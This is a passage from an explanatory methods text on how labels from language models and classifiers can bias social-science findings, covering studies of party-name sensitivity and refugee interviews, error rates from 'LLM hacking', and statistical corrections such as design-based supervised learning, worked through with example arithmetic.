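The researchers think the annotators caused the bias by giving lower ratings to posts about politicians they disliked. The experiment shows that much of the bias came from posts naming the politicians, but it is less clear whether the fault lay in the ratings or in the posts, which may have been more negative about the government. The researchers doubt this second explanation because the average rating of the posts about each politician did not explain the model's bias. But biased annotators would have lowered those averages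 too, so the check counts against both explanations.

It is unclear whether the annotators' own politics caused the model's bias. Fifteen of the 20 annotators answered a short questionnaire, and all 15 supported the freedom of gay and lesbian people to live as they wish. Yet the model did not favour New Left over Confederation. If the annotators' views were responsible, dislike of the government fits the results better than a general preference for the left.

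### The same sentence from a different party

General models also respond to party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They had two ChatGPT models and two Llama models classify each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration, both without a party name and with each of four party names in turn.

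Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Party names still affected the models' labels when the prompt included an instruction to ignore them.

In the 2018 experiment that supplied the statements, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found that human coders also responded to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the models are more sensitive than people, though how much more depends on the calculation. According to the earlier version of their study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), naming the Greens made people 22 points more likely to choose "positive". A comparable regression gives 45.6 points for the models,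 but the researchers' more conservative regression gives the 13.9 points reported above.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that knowing which party wrote a sentence can help a model label it more accurately, if the model's associations with that party are correct. A promise of "modern" immigration policy, for example, may mean something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But using the party name makes a comparison of the parties circular. If the model labels a vague sentence as negative because the Freedom Party wrote it, the researcher can't use that label as evidence that the party writes more negatively. Removing party names before labelling would help, although other words can also identify a party.

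### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested whether a model's errors depended on who was speaking. It used 2,407 interviews from Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and local residents described their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambitions.

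The researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, all of which are general models. Each prompt contained detailed instructions and four worked examples. For comparison, they trained a small classifier for each theme on the sociologists' codes, though these classifiers were not specialised language models.

The small classifiers were 96.9% accurate on interviews held back for testing, and ChatGPT was 90.9%. The researchers then tested whether each model's errors were related to characteristics such as refugee status, sex and education. They found a significant relationship for one of 19 themes with the small classifiers, which is about what chance would produce, and for many themes with the general models.

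These errors changed the findings. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their hosts did. With ChatGPT's codes, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had lower ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes did not support.

Ashwin and colleagues helped develop the method behind the small classifiers, and the general models they compared it with are now old. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a researcher would still need expert codes to check whether the remaining errors differed between refugees and hosts. Ashwin and colleagues argue that anyone who has collected those codes might as well train a classifier on them. In the journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) say only that this "may be preferable".

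### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how common such false findings are across 37 labelling tasks from social science. They used 18 general models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, none of them specialised. They tested each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, by running the same regression on human labels and on the models' labels.

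When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26.3% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion is half the sum of these three rates, or about 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

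This doesn't mean that 31% of published studies using such models are wrong. The measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, however common each is in practice. It also counts a change from P = 0.04 to P = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found that error rates were highest near the 5% threshold but remained substantial far from it.

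High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. On several tasks, the models' labels distorted the findings more than labels with the same F1 score but random errors. One would expect this if the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination produced a false one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. A conventional fine-tuned classifier offers fewer such choices because it has no prompt to reword.

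Fine-tuning on human labels may also reduce exaggerated effects. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* compares human and model labels for the ideology of news articles. An article's sentiment regularly had a larger effect on the labels from general models without fine-tuning than on the human labels, and fine-tuning often reduced that effect.

### Using a random sample to correct the result

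A researcher can correct the result without correcting every label. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, people label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate and remove the effect of the classifier's errors:

1. The classifier labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, recording each text's probability of selection, and experts label it.
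3. A second model learns to predict the expert label from the classifier's label and other known facts, such as the speaker's party. To avoid overfitting, the software splits the texts into groups and makes the predictions for each group with a model trained on the others.
4. The software calculates a corrected value for every text.
5. The researcher uses the corrected values in the regression in place of the labels.

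The corrected value is

Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the second model's prediction, Y is the expert label (1 for hostile, 0 for not), R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's probability of being selected for expert labelling. If no expert labelled the text, the last term is zero and the corrected value equals the prediction.

In the example of the two parties, suppose experts label a random 10% of the speeches, so π is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let g be the classifier's own label, and suppose the sample exactly mirrors the full set. Among party B's 100 sampled speeches, the experts find four hostile ones that the classifier missed and 12 harmless ones that it flagged. Each missed speech gets a value of 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, and each wrongly flagged one gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The total for party B changes from 280 to 280 + 4 × 10 −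 12 × 10 = 200, the correct 20%. For party A, the four missed speeches and four wrongly flagged ones cancel out, so the total stays at 200.

A value of −9 works in an average because each error in the sample stands for about ten in the full set. The method can therefore correct a comparison between parties. But −9 makes no sense as a label for one speech, so a moderator can't use the method to decide which speeches to remove.

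The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate and its errors are not random, as long as the expert labels are right and every text had a known, non-zero chance of being selected for experts to check. If experts checked only the speeches that the classifier flagged, they would not find the hostile ones it missed. The researcher also needs the whole collection at the start, because a sample of last year's speeches may not represent the classifier's errors on next year's.

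### Modelling the classifier's errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues developed an alternative that models the errors directly. It combines an equation for the research question (how likely a speech is to be hostile, given the party) with one for the classifier (how likely it is to flag a speech, given the party and whether the speech is hostile). The expert labels show how often the classifier makes each kind of error. For all the other speeches, the software considers both possible true labels and weights them by their probability:

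P(flagged) = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The software finds the values that best fit all the data. One of these values is p, the true share of hostile speeches. For party B, 0.28 = p × 0.80 + (1 − p) × 0.15, so p = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%. The same calculation for party A also gives 20%.

This method depends on describing the classifier's errors correctly. If the researcher used the average false-alarm rate of 10% for both parties, the estimates would be 14% for party A and 26% for party B, and the correction would widen the false gap from 8 points to 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulations where the classifier was about 73% accurate. Only theirs worked for both outcomes and explanatory variables when the errors were related to other variables in the study. It is available in the R package misclassificationmodels.

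### The cost in hand labels

Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets, using labels from a general model called Flan-UL2. They estimated the share of texts in each category from about 500 texts, 100 of which experts had labelled. The table shows the typical error in percentage points (the root mean squared error) for some of the datasets. The last column shows how often the uncorrected 95% confidence interval contained the true share; it should do so about 95% of the time.

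| Task | Model's accuracy | Uncorrected | 100 expert labels alone | Corrected | Uncorrected interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67.2% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17.4% |

The corrected intervals contained the true value at least 94% of the time on all four tasks. But the corrected estimates were only slightly more precise than those from the 100 expert labels alone, and the gain was especially small where the model was inaccurate.

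In the example of the two parties, with 100 expert labels per party, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about 11 points using the expert labels alone and, at best, about 9 points after correction. The correction would remove the false eight-point gap, but the study would often miss a real gap of that size. With 400 labels per party, the margins would be about 5.5 and 4.7 points.

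Baumann and colleagues compared the options on a much wider range of hypotheses. When they simply mixed human and model labels, they found a false difference 30% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% when they used 100 human labels alone. Confidence-driven inference, a newer correction that directs people towards texts the model has probably mislabelled, reduced the false-difference rate to the intended 5%. But the corrections also missed real differences more often than simple mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points.

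On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used a model. That result comes from datasets of at most about 10,000 texts. In a collection of millions, an accurate classifier could add more information to the same 1,000 labels.

Newer methods try to ensure that using a classifier never makes an estimate less precise. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes a regression version of the correction that is easy to apply to the two parties:

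corrected gap = expert gap in sample + M × (classifier gap in all speeches − classifier gap in sample)

Suppose that, by chance, the experts find a gap of 3 points in their sample. The classifier finds a gap of 11 points in the same sample and 8 points in all the speeches. The sample therefore seems to exaggerate the gap by 3 points, and with M = 1 the corrected gap is 3 + (8 − 11) = 0. The software sets a smaller M when the classifier's labels are less informative, and with M = 0 the estimate uses only the expert labels.

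### When the human labels are biased

All these corrections depend on the human labels being correct. Suppose the experts find every hostile speech but also mislabel 10% of party B's harmless speeches as hostile, and make no such mistakes about party A. They would label 20% of party A's speeches as hostile and 28% of party B's. Design-based supervised learning would then reproduce the false eight-point gap, and a larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around it.

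The Austrian experiment suggests this risk is realistic, because human coders also judged identical statements differently when the party changed. Hiding the party's name from the experts would reduce the risk. Recruiting annotators with different political views might help too, although Plisiecki and colleagues warn that balancing every relevant characteristic would take a very large team. Labels from a database such as ACLED can have the same fault.

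The experts should also work without seeing the classifier's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara) reports an experiment with 350 annotators in which suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster. If the experts accept some of the classifier's mistakes, those mistakes will count as correct labels, and the correction will leave them in the result.
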